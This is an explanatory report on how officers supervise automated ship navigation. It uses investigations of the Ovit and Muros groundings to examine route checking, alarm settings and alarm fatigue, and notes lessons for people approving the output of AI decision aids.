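# Human Oversight of Automated Ship Navigation: What Accident Investigations Show and What Applies to AI Decision Aids

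## How an automated ship's bridge works and what the watch officer supervises

Automated ship navigation is the use of linked electronic equipment to find a ship's position, show it on a digital chart and steer the ship along a planned route. Merchant ships have carried autopilots since the 1920s, and satellite positioning and electronic charts have since replaced most of the plotting officers did by hand. An officer on the bridge supervises the equipment and is responsible for the ship's safety. Government investigators have examined many groundings and collisions in which that supervision failed. Their reports are also relevant to how well people can oversee artificial intelligence (AI) that recommends or carries out decisions.

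The officer of the watch (OOW) supervises the automation on a ship's bridge. The OOW is in charge of navigation for a set period, commonly four hours, and is often alone on the bridge. What an OOW can notice or prevent depends on where the equipment gets its information and which tasks the rules leave to people.

### From the sensors to the rudder

The Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS) is central to most modern bridges. It shows the ship's position on a digital chart and can warn of dangers ahead. One warning uses the safety contour, the depth line that the ECDIS treats as the boundary between safe and unsafe water for that ship. The ECDIS gets almost all its measurements from other instruments, and the autopilot also relies on other instruments.

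| Instrument | What it supplies | Where the data goes |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS receiver (satellite positioning, of which GPS is the best-known system) | Position, plus course and speed over the ground | ECDIS, track-keeping autopilot, the ship's own AIS broadcasts |
| Gyrocompass | Heading, the direction in which the bow points | Autopilot, radar, ECDIS, AIS |
| Speed log | Speed, usually through the water | Radar, ECDIS, and the autopilot in some turns |
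| Radar | Distance and direction of ships, coast and buoys, from their echoes | Its own screen, and often the ECDIS as an overlay |
| AIS (Automatic Identification System) receiver | Identity, position, course and speed, as other ships broadcast them | ECDIS and radar screens |

Equipment linked in this way forms an integrated bridge system. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set requirements for such systems in its *Adoption of New Amended Performance Standards* (1996). Each part should report its own status and the age and validity of its essential data, and the officer should be able to see the source of each figure. A fault in one part should leave the others working, except for functions that depend directly on the faulty part's information.

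A single GNSS receiver may feed the chart, the autopilot and the AIS transmitter, in which case a wrong position appears in all three. Agreement between the displays is then no evidence that the position is right.

Officers may think of the bridge as one system rather than a set of separate sources. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) and the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board (DMAIB) studied how people use ECDIS by interviewing 155 users and making observations on 31 ships in European waters in 2018, according to MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published* (2021). DMAIB found that users on highly integrated bridges did not clearly distinguish the ECDIS from the other equipment and talked about all of it as one system. Such interviews show that some users think this way, but they are a poor guide to how common the habit is across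 the world's fleet.

The distinction between sources matters most for radar and AIS, which can put similar-looking symbols on the same screen. Radar detects an object by its echo. The 1996 standard required a radar with its antenna 15 metres above the sea to show a ship of 5,000 gross tonnage at seven nautical miles and a ten-metre boat at three. AIS relays what another ship's equipment transmits, including any errors, and does not show a vessel that is not transmitting. Nearly everyone in the ECDIS study regarded radar plotting as the primary tool for avoiding collisions, but some seemed to accept without question AIS-based predictions of how close another ship would pass. DMAIB attributed this partly to the data's general accuracy and partly to users forgetting where the predictions came from.

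### Hand steering, heading control and track control

In hand steering, a helmsman turns the wheel on the officer's orders. In heading control, the autopilot moves the rudder to keep the bow pointing in the direction the officer has set. In track control, the autopilot steers the ship along a programmed route and corrects for sideways drift.

Heading control and track control behave differently in a current. If a ship heads due north at 15 knots in a 2-knot current flowing east, heading control keeps the bow pointing north, and after an hour the ship is two nautical miles east of its intended line. The off-heading alarm does not sound, because the ship is still on the heading the officer ordered. A track control system would point the bow about 8 degrees west of north (the angle whose sine is 2/15), so that the ship's westward motion cancels the current.

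Track control needs the ship's position, so it must be linked to an electronic position-fixing system, usually a GNSS receiver, as the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency explains in *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025). Heading control can work from a compass alone. With track control, a false satellite position can lead the system to steer the ship off its route while the display shows the ship on the route.

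International rules require ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and upward to carry either an autopilot or a track control system, but no ship has to have track control. Most smaller vessels have an autopilot anyway. The technical rules for track control change slowly. The International Electrotechnical Commission's current test standard, *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2025), still applies performance standards that IMO adopted in 1998.

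Under the 1996 standard, a single control within easy reach of the OOW must switch the ship to hand steering within three seconds, whatever the rudder's position and even if the automatic system has failed. If the officer switches from track control to heading control, the ship holds the heading it had at that moment and does not resume following the route until someone deliberately selects track control again. The bridge must have an indicator showing the steering method in use, but the officer is responsible for checking it.

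### The people on the bridge and the company ashore

The master, or captain, commands the ship and decides how many people each watch needs. The officer of the watch (OOW) acts as the master's representative. The international code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, reprinted in the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), makes the OOW "primarily responsible at all times" for safe navigation. If the master comes onto the bridge, the OOW keeps that responsibility until the master specifically takes it over and both of them understand that this has happened. A pilot, who comes aboard with local knowledge, does not relieve the master or the OOW of their duties.

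A lookout watches and listens, and may have no other task that interferes. A helmsman who is steering normally does not count as the lookout. The officer of the watch may be the sole lookout only in daylight, after careful assessment of weather, traffic and nearby dangers, and only if help can reach the bridge immediately.

These arrangements rest on Rule 5 of the international collision regulations, which requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout by eye and ear. The lookout must also use "all available means" that suit the circumstances, as quoted in IMO's *COLREG*. Radar, AIS and ECDIS all count as available means, so an officer breaks the rule by ignoring them or by looking at nothing else. Rule 7 also warns against assumptions based on scanty information, especially from radar.

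Two parties ashore also influence the watch. A vessel traffic service (VTS) is a shore station that monitors ships in busy waters and can inform, advise or instruct them. The company that operates the ship maintains a safety management system, a set of written procedures for running the ship safely, which governs much of the OOW's work. Some of the procedures that DMAIB encountered prescribed how officers should set up the ECDIS. This helped users who did not know the equipment well and made practice more consistent, but it also discouraged people from adjusting the display, and the prescribed settings did not always suit the waters the ship was in. International rules forbid the company to prevent the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety at sea.

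### Approving and monitoring during a four-hour watch

People who design automated systems often promise a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers two different jobs. The person may have to approve an action before the system takes it, or may watch a system that acts by itself and can intervene. The officer of the watch (OOW) does both, sometimes within a few minutes.

On an ordinary watch from midnight to four, a cargo ship might be following a coast at 15 knots in clear weather, with a lookout on the bridge. The relieving officer arrives early because the code forbids taking over before the eyes have adjusted to the dark. The officer reads the master's standing orders, confirms the ship's position, course and speed, and goes through the compass errors, the traffic in sight and the hazards expected during the watch. The officers delay the handover if the ship is in the middle of avoiding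 something.

For the first hour the ship runs under track control. The autopilot makes many small rudder movements, which the OOW does not approve individually. The OOW monitors the ship by comparing its heading, position and speed with the plan, and by checking the satellite position by an independent means, such as a radar range and bearing of a headland. The code specifies "sufficiently frequent intervals" for these checks, and the officer decides how often that is. At 15 knots, a ship travels almost four nautical miles between checks made 15 minutes apart. A bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) sounds an alarm unless the officer shows at set intervals that someone is present and alert.

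Shortly after one o'clock the lookout reports fishing boats ahead. The OOW takes compass bearings of them, decides to pass to the right, switches to heading control and orders the turn by dialling in a new heading. In heavier traffic the OOW would also call a helmsman. Regulations in the Irish Statute Book, for instance, require the master to arrange, where practicable, for a qualified helmsman to be available without delay before the ship enters such waters. The concern, as AMSA explains it, is that under automatic steering it is highly dangerous to let a situation develop until an officer without help has to stop keeping lookout to take emergency action.

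Once the boats are astern, the OOW wants to rejoin the route. Track control can do the steering, but the system cannot re-engage it without the officer's approval. That approval is a useful check only if the officer first looks at the water between the ship and the route. The 1996 standard includes other steps that need the operator's approval. After a power interruption, for example, safety-related automatic functions should resume only when the operator confirms them.

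For the rest of the watch, the OOW goes back to monitoring, with some fixed tasks. At least once in the four hours, the OOW tests the automatic pilot manually and works out the error of the standard compass. A lighthouse should come into view at about a quarter past three. If it does not, the OOW must notify the master immediately, even if every screen looks normal and no alarm has sounded. The OOW must also notify the master immediately if land appears unexpectedly or if the OOW is in any doubt. If the ship's safety requires immediate action, the OOW must act without waiting for the master.

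The two jobs differ in what happens when the officer does nothing. A ship waiting for approval to resume its route does not begin the planned manoeuvre and stays on its present heading, which may or may not be safe. Under track control, the ship makes the next turn anyway. Doing nothing then has the same effect as approving the turn, and the arrangement gives an observer no way to tell whether the officer agreed with it or was thinking about something else.

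### Automation bias and mode confusion

Two terms from research on automation describe ways in which a supervisor can go wrong while the equipment appears to be working.

Automation bias is giving automated output more weight than it deserves, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing a problem the system did not flag. Suppose the electronic chart display (ECDIS) calculates from Automatic Identification System (AIS) data that an approaching ship will pass a mile clear. Through the window, the officer of the watch can see that the ship is getting closer while its compass bearing stays the same, the standard sign of a collision course. The officer still keeps the same course because the display shows that the ship will pass a mile away.

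Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what state an automated system is in. Suppose an OOW leaves track control to pass a fishing boat, later presses the button to resume it, and does not notice that the system failed to register the press. The officer expects the ship to turn by itself at the next point on the route. The ship is still under heading control, so it goes straight on, and the off-heading alarm does not sound because the ship is holding its set heading.

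In the first case, an independent observation contradicts the machine and the officer discounts it. In the second, every sensor may be accurate, and fixing the ship's position more carefully before the turn would not reveal the mistake, so the officer has to check the mode. An accident can involve both problems. An officer can also miss a danger because of fatigue, distraction or poor training when neither problem is present.

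### What safety investigators do

Much of the public evidence on how bridge supervision fails comes from a small number of government bodies that aim to prevent future accidents. The MAIB is a fairly typical one. Its *Information Leaflet* (2026) describes four teams of inspectors with backgrounds in navigation, engineering, naval architecture or fishing. They investigate what happened, how and why, and what could prevent it from happening again. The branch does not apportion blame, establish liability or prosecute anyone.

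The branch's inspectors visit the ship, interview the crew and people ashore, and recover the voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box. Before publishing a report, the branch sends the draft to stakeholders and anyone whose reputation it could affect. They have 30 days to check the facts and analysis and propose corrections. The branch's recommendations have no legal force, but recipients must report whether they accept them, and the branch normally publishes the comments of those who refuse.

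DMAIB does the same work in Denmark. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in marine, aviation and other forms of transport. It publishes a "probable cause" and, like the others, does not determine legal liability. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) covers aviation, rail and maritime accidents, and its statutory purpose is to avoid similar occurrences "rather than to ascribe blame to any person".

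Separate proceedings settle blame and compensation, sometimes using the same data. In MarineLink's *ECDIS & Maritime Accident Investigation*, Captain Paul Whyte of the marine consultancy LOC describes how electronic records help the parties to a collision agree on liability and costs without a trial. New Zealand law keeps the safety inquiry apart from such disputes. TAIC can compel organisations to disclose information, but statements made to it are protected, and nobody can use its reports in regulatory, criminal or civil proceedings, although a coroner's inquiry may use them. Its chief executive, Martin Sawyers, told maritime lawyers that regulators exist because people cannot act with impunity, while the commission looks beyond individual blame to the failures in the system that led to the accident, according to a 2022 account from the Maritime Law Association of Australia and New Zealand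 (MLAANZ). When one of these bodies writes that an OOW did not check a position, it is explaining the accident rather than judging the officer, and other experts may dispute the explanation.

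## Checking the route before the ship follows it

If a planned route crosses a sandbank, the officer of the watch (OOW) will not discover this by comparing the ship's position with the route, so someone has to check the route itself. International rules require the master to ensure before each voyage that the whole route has been planned using adequate charts. In practice, a more junior officer usually draws the route and the master approves it.

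### How officers draw and check a route

The planner marks waypoints on the electronic chart display (ECDIS), which joins them with straight legs. Planners often reuse stored sections, such as a harbour approach, and can alter a route by dragging a waypoint. Moving one waypoint shifts the legs on both sides of it, and either leg may then cross a danger it previously avoided.

An automatic check then searches the chart data for dangers within a set distance, called the cross-track limit, on either side of each leg. The search covers every leg, however long the voyage, but it depends on the charts and settings in use. Before the bulk carrier Universal Durban grounded in Indonesia in 2017, someone had accidentally deleted the detailed chart of the area. The officers used a coarser one, and the automatic check missed a danger inside the limit, according to a list of groundings compiled by DMAIB.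 The check also may not stop anyone from using an unsafe route. The navigator of the Australian patrol vessel Roebuck Bay expected the ECDIS to refuse to save a route over a charted danger, but it accepted one over a reef, and the vessel grounded there.

The planner also inspects the route by eye, and how much this reveals depends on the scale of the chart. Electronic charts come in separate files for purposes ranging from ocean overviews to berthing. The coarser files simplify the depth contours and leave out detail, which enlarging the chart does not restore. When a chart is enlarged too far, the ECDIS shows a pattern of lines known as "jail bars", which AMSA's *Maritime safety awareness bulletin issue 14* tells officers not to accept. On a suitable chart, a person can notice that a route passes on the wrong side of a buoy, an error that may not stand out in a long list of warnings.

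The master's approval adds a second, usually more experienced person, who may know the waters or question the planner's assumptions. It helps much less if the master looks at the same coarse chart or signs without checking the route. At each change of watch, the relieving officer reviews a manageable distance, about 50 nautical miles for four hours at 12.5 knots, and can catch changes made after the master's approval. But the change of watch is a busy time, and the ship may already be close to the danger.

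### Ovit on the Varne Bank, 2013

Ovit, a 117-metre tanker carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Italy, ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait at 04:34 UTC on 18 September 2013. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), the third officer had drawn the route three days earlier, while the ship was at anchor. The route had 47 waypoints, covered 2,750 nautical miles and went directly over the bank.

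The third officer was on his first contract since qualifying. The second officer was formally the navigator but expected to leave the ship soon, so the master asked the third officer, who was likely to take over as navigator, to plan the route. The third officer scrolled along the route, zooming in on each leg, and answered "no" to a checklist question about routing hazards. Nobody filled in a separate checklist for planning on ECDIS. The second officer did not supervise the work, the master did not check the route, and the officers held no briefing before they sailed.

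After the accident, the automatic check listed the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank and marked the route as unsafe at the top of the page. When MAIB showed this page to the ship's officers, they took the words "no alarms" lower down to mean that the route had no hazards. The words referred to the data coming into the system. Opening the page before departure might therefore not have helped them.

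The master was poorly prepared to correct his officers. He had taken a course on this ECDIS model with junior officers and found it embarrassing to ask questions. After three months on board, he still lacked confidence with the system and relied on officers who could not use it effectively either.

The chief officer took over the watch at 02:30, with a cadet as lookout, and did not examine the route ahead. He set the ECDIS to the same scale as the radar beside it. This enlarged a chart made for 1:350,000 to about 1:150,000, and jail bars appeared across the screen. A 1:45,000 chart of the area was on board, but the function that would have loaded it automatically was off. The cadet saw flashing white lights ahead and did not report them. When MAIB reconstructed the voyage in a simulator, the buoys on either side of the bank came into view about 25 minutes before the grounding.

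#### The alarms on board

Ovit's ECDIS searched for dangers in a guard zone that extended 25 degrees to each side of the bow and as far ahead as the ship would travel in 15 minutes, about three nautical miles. An alarm required by international standards should have gone off when the zone reached the safety contour. However, the option to display and highlight dangers was set to "never", and MAIB considered it almost certain that this had disabled the alarm.

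The safety contour was also unsuitable. The company's formula added the ship's draught to its squat, the extra amount by which a moving ship sinks in the water, and multiplied the result by 1.5:

(7.9 m + 1.0 m) × 1.5 = 13.35 m

The ECDIS would then have used the next deeper contour on the chart, at 20 metres, but the setting was the manufacturer's default of 30 metres. Ovit crossed the 30-metre contour at 02:51 without harm and again at 04:17 on its way to the bank. Crossing it had probably become routine, and the display was a poor guide to where the water was safe.

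A separate grounding alarm depended on the safety depth, which was 13 metres. In the reconstruction, the ship passed over a charted depth of 13 metres at 04:27, which triggered this alarm seven minutes before the grounding. On the real bridge, the warning could appear only on the screen. The cross-track limit was zero, so any deviation from the route caused an alert, and the system's log contained many alerts.

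Two sources describe the silent alarm on the tanker Ovit differently. MAIB's web summary, *Grounding of oil/chemical tanker Ovit* (2014), describes the audible alarm as "disabled", which suggests that someone turned it off. Steamship Mutual's insurance bulletin, *The Importance of ECDIS Training and Familiarisation, and Good Watch-Keeping Practice*, describes it as "inoperative". The evidence in MAIB's full report supports "inoperative", because the output port that should have sent the signal to the speaker was not configured. MAIB could not determine whether the alarm had never worked on board or someone had tampered with it later. The officers knew about the defect and had not reported it.

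#### The coastguard's warning and the next 19 minutes

Dover Coastguard had a warning system that did not depend on the ship's route or settings. Its vessel traffic service (VTS), the Channel Navigation Information Service, had a radar guard zone around the Varne Bank. At 04:11 an alarm sounded in the operations room because Ovit was about six minutes from the zone.

The operator could "acknowledge" the alarm, which would then sound again when the ship entered the zone, or "authorise" the ship, which cancelled the alarm. The second option was meant for ships that could cross the bank safely. The operator, an unqualified trainee who was talking to another vessel, authorised Ovit and returned to the conversation. The two fully qualified senior members of the watch were on a meal break and had left nobody in charge. The training did not specifically cover the alarm, and staff had received the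 procedure only by email. Because Dover later reached Ovit by radio without difficulty, MAIB concluded that a clear warning at 04:11 would have had a good chance of preventing the grounding.

When the ship stopped at 04:34, the chief officer did not realise that it was aground. An engine alarm sounded three minutes later, and he concluded that the machinery had failed. He telephoned the master, who stayed in his cabin. The second engineer then reported that one of the propulsion units was available, but the ship did not move when the chief officer tried it.

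At 04:49 the coastguard told him that Ovit might be on the Varne Bank. He replied that the ship had an engine breakdown and, when asked, said there were about ten metres of water under the keel. At about 04:53, nineteen minutes after the grounding, he zoomed in on the ECDIS and saw that the ship was in shallow water. Ovit floated free on the rising tide just under three hours after it grounded, with only superficial damage.

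### Muros on Haisborough Sand, 2016

The planner on the cargo ship Muros, the second officer, was more capable. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017) describes her as familiar with the ECDIS and trusted by the master. She planned the voyage from Teesport, in north-east England, to Rochefort in France. The master signed the plan after the ship had sailed, as he usually did.

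On the evening of 2 December 2016, during his own watch, the master realised that the plan did not follow the shorter route he knew better. When the second officer arrived at 23:50 to relieve him, he told her to change the plan, and left the bridge about 20 minutes later. She then had to keep the watch and revise the plan at the same time.

She dragged four waypoints westward and looked along the new route from south to north. Near a shoal called Cross Sand, the line seemed close to shallow water, so she zoomed in and found it was more than a mile clear. Farther north, the line looked about as close to Haisborough Sand, but she did not zoom in because she assumed the margin would be similar.

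MAIB repeated her check on the same model of ECDIS. The route crossed the ten-metre contour near Cross Sand on the coarse 1:700,000 chart, but was more than two miles from the contour on the 1:90,000 chart. The coarse chart had exaggerated the danger at Cross Sand, which made it easier to dismiss a real danger at Haisborough Sand.

Saving the new route started an automatic check, which produced more than 3,000 warnings for the voyage from berth to berth, including for the risk of grounding on Haisborough Sand. The second officer assumed that most of them concerned the harbour approaches and cleared the window without examining them. She knew how to check a single leg but preferred to check by eye, because many of the warnings seemed trivial. DMAIB later found the same habit among other users, and those who did use the automatic check said they could easily miss a critical alert among the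 minor ones.

By 00:25 Muros was following the new route. The ship's draught was more than six metres. The charted depth over the middle of the sand was well below five metres, and the tide added only 1.2 metres. Muros crossed the ten-metre contour at about 02:18. Two minutes later the second officer noticed that the ship had slowed but did not work out why, and at 02:48 it ran aground. Six days later, salvors refloated the ship, which had a damaged rudder.

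On Muros, the guard zone was inactive, and someone had disabled the audible alarm through software that normally only service engineers use. Turning on the guard zone might not have been enough. In MAIB's simulations, the contour alarm worked only if the safety depth was at least as deep as the safety contour, and Muros had a safety depth of 7 metres and a safety contour of 8.5 metres. Ovit carried the same model, with a safety depth of 13 metres and a safety contour of 30 metres. If its software behaved the same way, these settings would have blocked the contour alarm even without the "never" setting.

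| Step | Ovit | Muros |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the route | Inexperienced third officer, three days before the grounding | Capable second officer, on watch, less than three hours before the grounding |
| Inspection by eye | Zoomed in on each leg but missed the bank | Zoomed in at Cross Sand but not at Haisborough Sand |
| Automatic check | Able to identify the bank, but not used properly | Identified the sand among more than 3,000 warnings, which the officer cleared |
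| Master's approval | Did not check the route | Ordered the revision but never saw it |
| Change of watch | Relieving officer did not examine the route ahead | No change of watch between the revision and the grounding |
| Audible alarm | Output not configured | Disabled in software |

On Muros, the second officer changed the route just after the handover, so no one else was due to review it until the next handover at 04:00. If the officer had made the change before the handover, the check at that point might have caught the error.

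### Staying on an unsafe route

Ovit followed its planned route fairly closely and was 202 metres from it when it stopped, but the route went over the bank. The cross-track figure on an ECDIS measures distance from the route, not from shallow water. Muros had a cross-track limit of half a nautical mile (about 930 metres), which looked reasonable. It was about 600 metres off its route when it made its last turn towards the sand, so it was still within the limit. Ovit would have been within it too. Track control would only have kept each ship closer to its route.

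The bulk carrier Lowlands Maine had grounded on the Varne Bank in April 2006 after the opposite mistake. Its planned route passed safely south of the bank, according to MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Lowlands Maine*. The chief officer found that the ship was south of the route and turned 15 degrees to starboard to rejoin it. The third officer then relieved him for a meal. A position fix showed the ship back on its route, where the plan called for a small turn to port, but the third officer kept the same heading. The ship crossed the route and ran onto the bank at 15.5 knots, in excellent visibility and with the master at the back of the bridge.

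Lowlands Maine would have been safe if it had followed its planned route, but Ovit and Muros grounded because they followed theirs. An officer who watches only the ship's distance from the route can keep the ship on it but can't tell whether the route is safe. Buoys could have revealed the danger in all three cases because they mark the bank. On Lowlands Maine, the third officer expected to pass between two particular buoys but did not positively identify them, and the ship passed between the wrong pair.

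### Several reviewers and no review

On Ovit, at least four officers had a reason to examine the route: the third officer who drew it, the second officer who was still the navigator, the master, and the chief officer who followed it. Extra reviewers add protection only if they check the route themselves. Suppose a careful reviewer misses one unsafe route in ten. Three reviewers who make their mistakes independently would all miss only one in a thousand, but if two of them assume that the third has checked properly, the group still misses one in ten.

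Even diligent reviewers may not be independent. Ovit's officers had attended the same type of course and misread the same page, so any of them could have repeated the error when checking the route again. The master of Muros seems to have treated his own check as less urgent because he was confident in the second officer. He had some reason to be, but she made a mistake on this voyage.

Paperwork can hide a failure to check the route, because a signature on a plan, like a click approving an AI system's output, does not show whether anyone examined what they approved. Two audits of Muros in early 2016 found nothing wrong with its navigation procedures. An inspector who visited Ovit ten days before it grounded described its passage plan as well prepared, but that was an earlier plan, made while the second officer was doing the navigator's job.

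### Remedies and the evidence for them

AMSA advises planners to use both the automatic check and a visual check at the most appropriate scale. Each can find dangers that the other misses, but on Muros the officer had both available and the route still went over the sand. Running the automatic check on only the altered legs would have given her a shorter list. MAIB also pointed out that the master could have kept the watch until she finished the revision, or that she could have called him to check it. Either would have taken little effort. MAIB made no formal recommendations; the company reminded its officers to follow procedures and tightened its rules on ECDIS settings.

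After Ovit, MAIB recommended annual performance checks of ECDIS equipment and better questions for inspectors to ask officers about it. It asked the manufacturer to make the safety contour more prominent and to ensure that the contour alarm worked. These measures could expose a silent alarm or an officer who does not understand the display, but they would not necessarily make a master look at a particular route.

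Training has a mixed record. In 2008 the cargo ship CFL Performer grounded on Haisborough Sand after the chief officer altered the route and the master did not check it. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel CFL Performer* (2008) reports that none of the ship's watchkeeping officers had any training in ECDIS. Eight years later Muros grounded on the same sand after a similar mistake, although its officers had taken both a general ECDIS course and one on their own equipment. DMAIB found that the users with the most expert knowledge had received extensive training from their companies, but it did not assess whether they had fewer accidents. It also found that e-learning was often ineffective, and Ovit's operator had adopted computer-based training after that ship grounded.

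Fewer and better-ranked warnings might help planners notice the important ones. DMAIB says new international rules for displaying charts have reduced the number of alarms "to some degree", but it gave no figures for route checks or accidents prevented. Its list of 15 groundings between 2008 and 2017 includes at least four in which officers planned a route over a charted danger. The list cannot show how often checks succeed, because it does not count unsafe routes that someone corrected before the ship reached the danger.

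Dover Coastguard now allows only watch managers to authorise a ship to cross the Varne Bank zone, and a qualified operator must sit beside any trainee who has not completed the VTS course. The coastguard also records each case in which a ship enters the zone and an operator has to intervene. Those records may eventually provide better evidence of how often a radio call made a ship turn away in time.

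## Setting alarms and responding to them

If nobody notices that a route crosses a shoal, an alarm on the electronic chart display (ECDIS) may still warn the officer of the watch (OOW) in time to turn. Whether the ship turns in time depends on settings that somebody chose earlier, sometimes weeks before, and on whether the officer investigates the alarm or only silences it.

### The settings an officer chooses

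Four settings do most of the work in warning of a grounding.

| Setting | What the ECDIS does with it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety contour | Marks the boundary between safe and unsafe water, and gives an alarm if the ship is about to cross it | Too shallow, and the ship can ground before reaching the line; too deep, and navigable water looks unsafe |
| Safety depth | Shows shallower individual depths in bold | The officer may confuse it with the safety contour |
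| Look-ahead zone | Searches the chart ahead of the ship for dangers | Too short, and there is little time to turn; too long or wide, and it picks up dangers the ship will never approach |
| Cross-track limit | Gives an alarm if the ship strays farther than this from its route, and sets the width of the automatic route check | Too narrow, and the alarm sounds whenever the ship avoids traffic, while the route check covers less water |

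Function names and details vary between manufacturers. A ferry's third officer told DMAIB about searching the manual for "guard zone" without finding it, because that manufacturer called the function "lookahead".

MAIB's *The grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) lists the five alarms that international performance standards require on every ECDIS: crossing the safety contour, leaving the route, losing the positioning system, approaching a critical point, and a mismatch between the coordinate systems of the chart and the position. If nobody enters a safety contour, the standards require it to default to 30 metres. An ECDIS can therefore be supplied with all five alarms and still give no useful warning on a particular ship.

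A ten-minute look-ahead zone reaches two nautical miles at 12 knots. If it extends only one degree to each side of the ship's track, it is about 130 metres wide at the far end and may not touch a shoal until the ship is heading for it. AMSA's *Navigation Safety* (2021) advises companies to balance the risk of too many alarms against the risk of too little time to steer clear. It also recommends varying the cross-track limit from leg to leg, depending on the hazards nearby, and leaving enough room to avoid other ships. This advice is sensible, but the officer still has to work out the values to set.

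### A chart with too few contours

Suppose a ship has a draught of 9 metres, sinks another half metre when moving, and must keep a metre of water under its keel, so it needs water at least 10.5 metres deep. The chart has contours only at 10 and 20 metres, so when the officer enters 10.5, the ECDIS uses the next deeper line, at 20 metres. The display then marks all the water between 10.5 and 20 metres as unsafe, although it is deep enough for the ship. On an evenly sloping seabed, that is 95% of the strip between the two contours.

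If the ship follows a channel 15 metres deep, it spends the whole passage in water marked unsafe. An alarm sounds before it enters, and others may follow wherever the route runs close to the 20-metre safety contour. The contour also doesn't separate the channel from a six-metre shoal beside it.

The officer could enter 10 metres instead. This would remove most of the unnecessary alerts, but the display would show water between 10 and 10.5 metres as safe. If the tide adds a metre, that water is deep enough, though only for a few hours.

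Voyage planners told DMAIB that defining safe water was their most common difficulty, whichever model of ECDIS they used. Some ignored the safety contour. Others used workarounds, some from recognised guidance and some unofficial, such as disabling the alarm, according to IIMS's *MAIB and DMAIB publish report on ECDIS use*. Even after training, some planners did not understand the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth.

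### How the international standard ranks alerts

On the bridge, the ECDIS, radar, steering, fire detection and other equipment can all give audible signals. IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) calls all such signals "alerts" and sorts them into four priority levels.

| Priority | Condition | How the officer learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or to the ship, requiring immediate action | A separate IMO code specifies the signals |
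| Alarm | Needs immediate attention and action to avoid a hazardous situation | Flashing message and a sound that continues until someone acknowledges it or the condition ends |
| Warning | Not immediately hazardous, but could become so | Flashing message and a brief sound |
| Caution | Needs more than ordinary attention | Steady message, with no need to acknowledge it |

If nobody acknowledges a warning, it should repeat or become an alarm within five minutes.

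Silencing an alert and acknowledging it are different actions. An officer may silence an alarm temporarily, but it should normally sound again if nobody acknowledges it within 30 seconds. A single action can silence all alerts, but the officer must acknowledge alarms and warnings one at a time. Alerts about a danger of collision or grounding should sound only at the equipment concerned, because the officer needs the radar or chart to judge the situation. Some engine alarms also appear on the bridge, but only the engineers can acknowledge them.

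The standard also calls for no more than one alert per situation "if practicable". It applies to central alert panels installed since July 2014, and IMO only recommends that governments encourage the use of these panels. Manufacturers can add their own alerts, as the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency notes in *Bridge alert management*.

Ranking alerts does not limit how many there are. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, compared IMO's general code on alerts with practice in the power and process industries and found that the code had no numerical targets for the total number of alarms. They also counted alarms on the bridges of two cruise ships of the same design, both of which met the 2010 standard. They recorded 352 alarms on an overnight voyage of about 16 hours between Minorca and Mallorca in calm weather, and 163, about one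 a minute, on a passage of 2 hours and 41 minutes through the Strait of Gibraltar.

Best practice in other industries is fewer than 30 alarms an hour, according to Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea*. The overnight voyage averaged 22 an hour and the Gibraltar passage 61. When asked how many alarms there had been, the officers at Gibraltar guessed between 50 and 70. They had apparently dealt with more than half of the alarms without remembering them. Cruise ships carry more equipment than most cargo ships, so these counts are a poor guide to alarm rates on other types of ship.

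### What officers do with the alerts

By the late 2010s, investigators had repeatedly found silent or badly set alarms in groundings. To find out whether these ships were typical, MAIB and DMAIB carried out interviews and shipboard observations between February and July 2018. In a joint statement about the study, published in 2021, the heads of the two bodies reported that most operators disabled the alarms or ignored the alerts.

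Some officers left the look-ahead zone or safety depth unset, muted the sound, or physically disabled the sounder if the equipment had no mute function. Others left the alarms on but accepted each alert without investigating it. DMAIB points out that both habits deal with the distraction but defeat the purpose of the alarms. Officers who disable the sounder lose warnings that might have come at a quiet moment, and those who accept every alert also accept the important one without investigating it.

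The investigators mostly blamed the design of the automatic warnings, which were hard to use and too crude for narrow waters. Frequent false alarms had eroded officers' confidence in them. Many officers also did not know how to make the warnings work better, and some avoided changing the settings because they feared they could not restore them.

The study cites a survey that the Shipowners' Club, a marine insurer, ran in 2017 and 2018 with psychologists at Royal Holloway, University of London, and published as *Investigating the effects of bridge alarms*. In the survey, 45% of respondents agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating because alarms repeatedly go off for no apparent reason.

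| Rank | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Masters | 44% |
| Chief officers | 41% |
| Second officers | 48% |
| Third officers | 60% |

The survey also found that 89% considered false alarms a problem, and 57% disagreed that alarms had different sounds for different levels of urgency.

The 45% is the share of respondents who held this view of crews, not the share of alarms that crews silence or of officers who admitted doing it themselves. The club distributed the questionnaire through trade publications and its own channels, so people annoyed by alarms may have been more likely to answer. It reports that 56 people made up 24% of the participants, which implies about 233 in total. Most were masters, so the figure for third officers probably comes from a small group, and the gap between the ranks may be partly due to chance. The survey still supports the study's conclusion that the habit is not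 confined to ships that have accidents.

### The share of alerts that are real

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts if real dangers are rare. Suppose an ECDIS checks the water ahead 1,000 times, and there is a real danger during two of those checks. If it detects 99% of dangers and gives a false alert on 5% of the other checks, it will produce about 50 false alerts and two real ones. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

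The share of alerts that are real is:

(base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alert rate]

= (0.002 × 0.99) ÷ [(0.002 × 0.99) + (0.998 × 0.05)]

= 0.00198 ÷ 0.05188

≈ 4%

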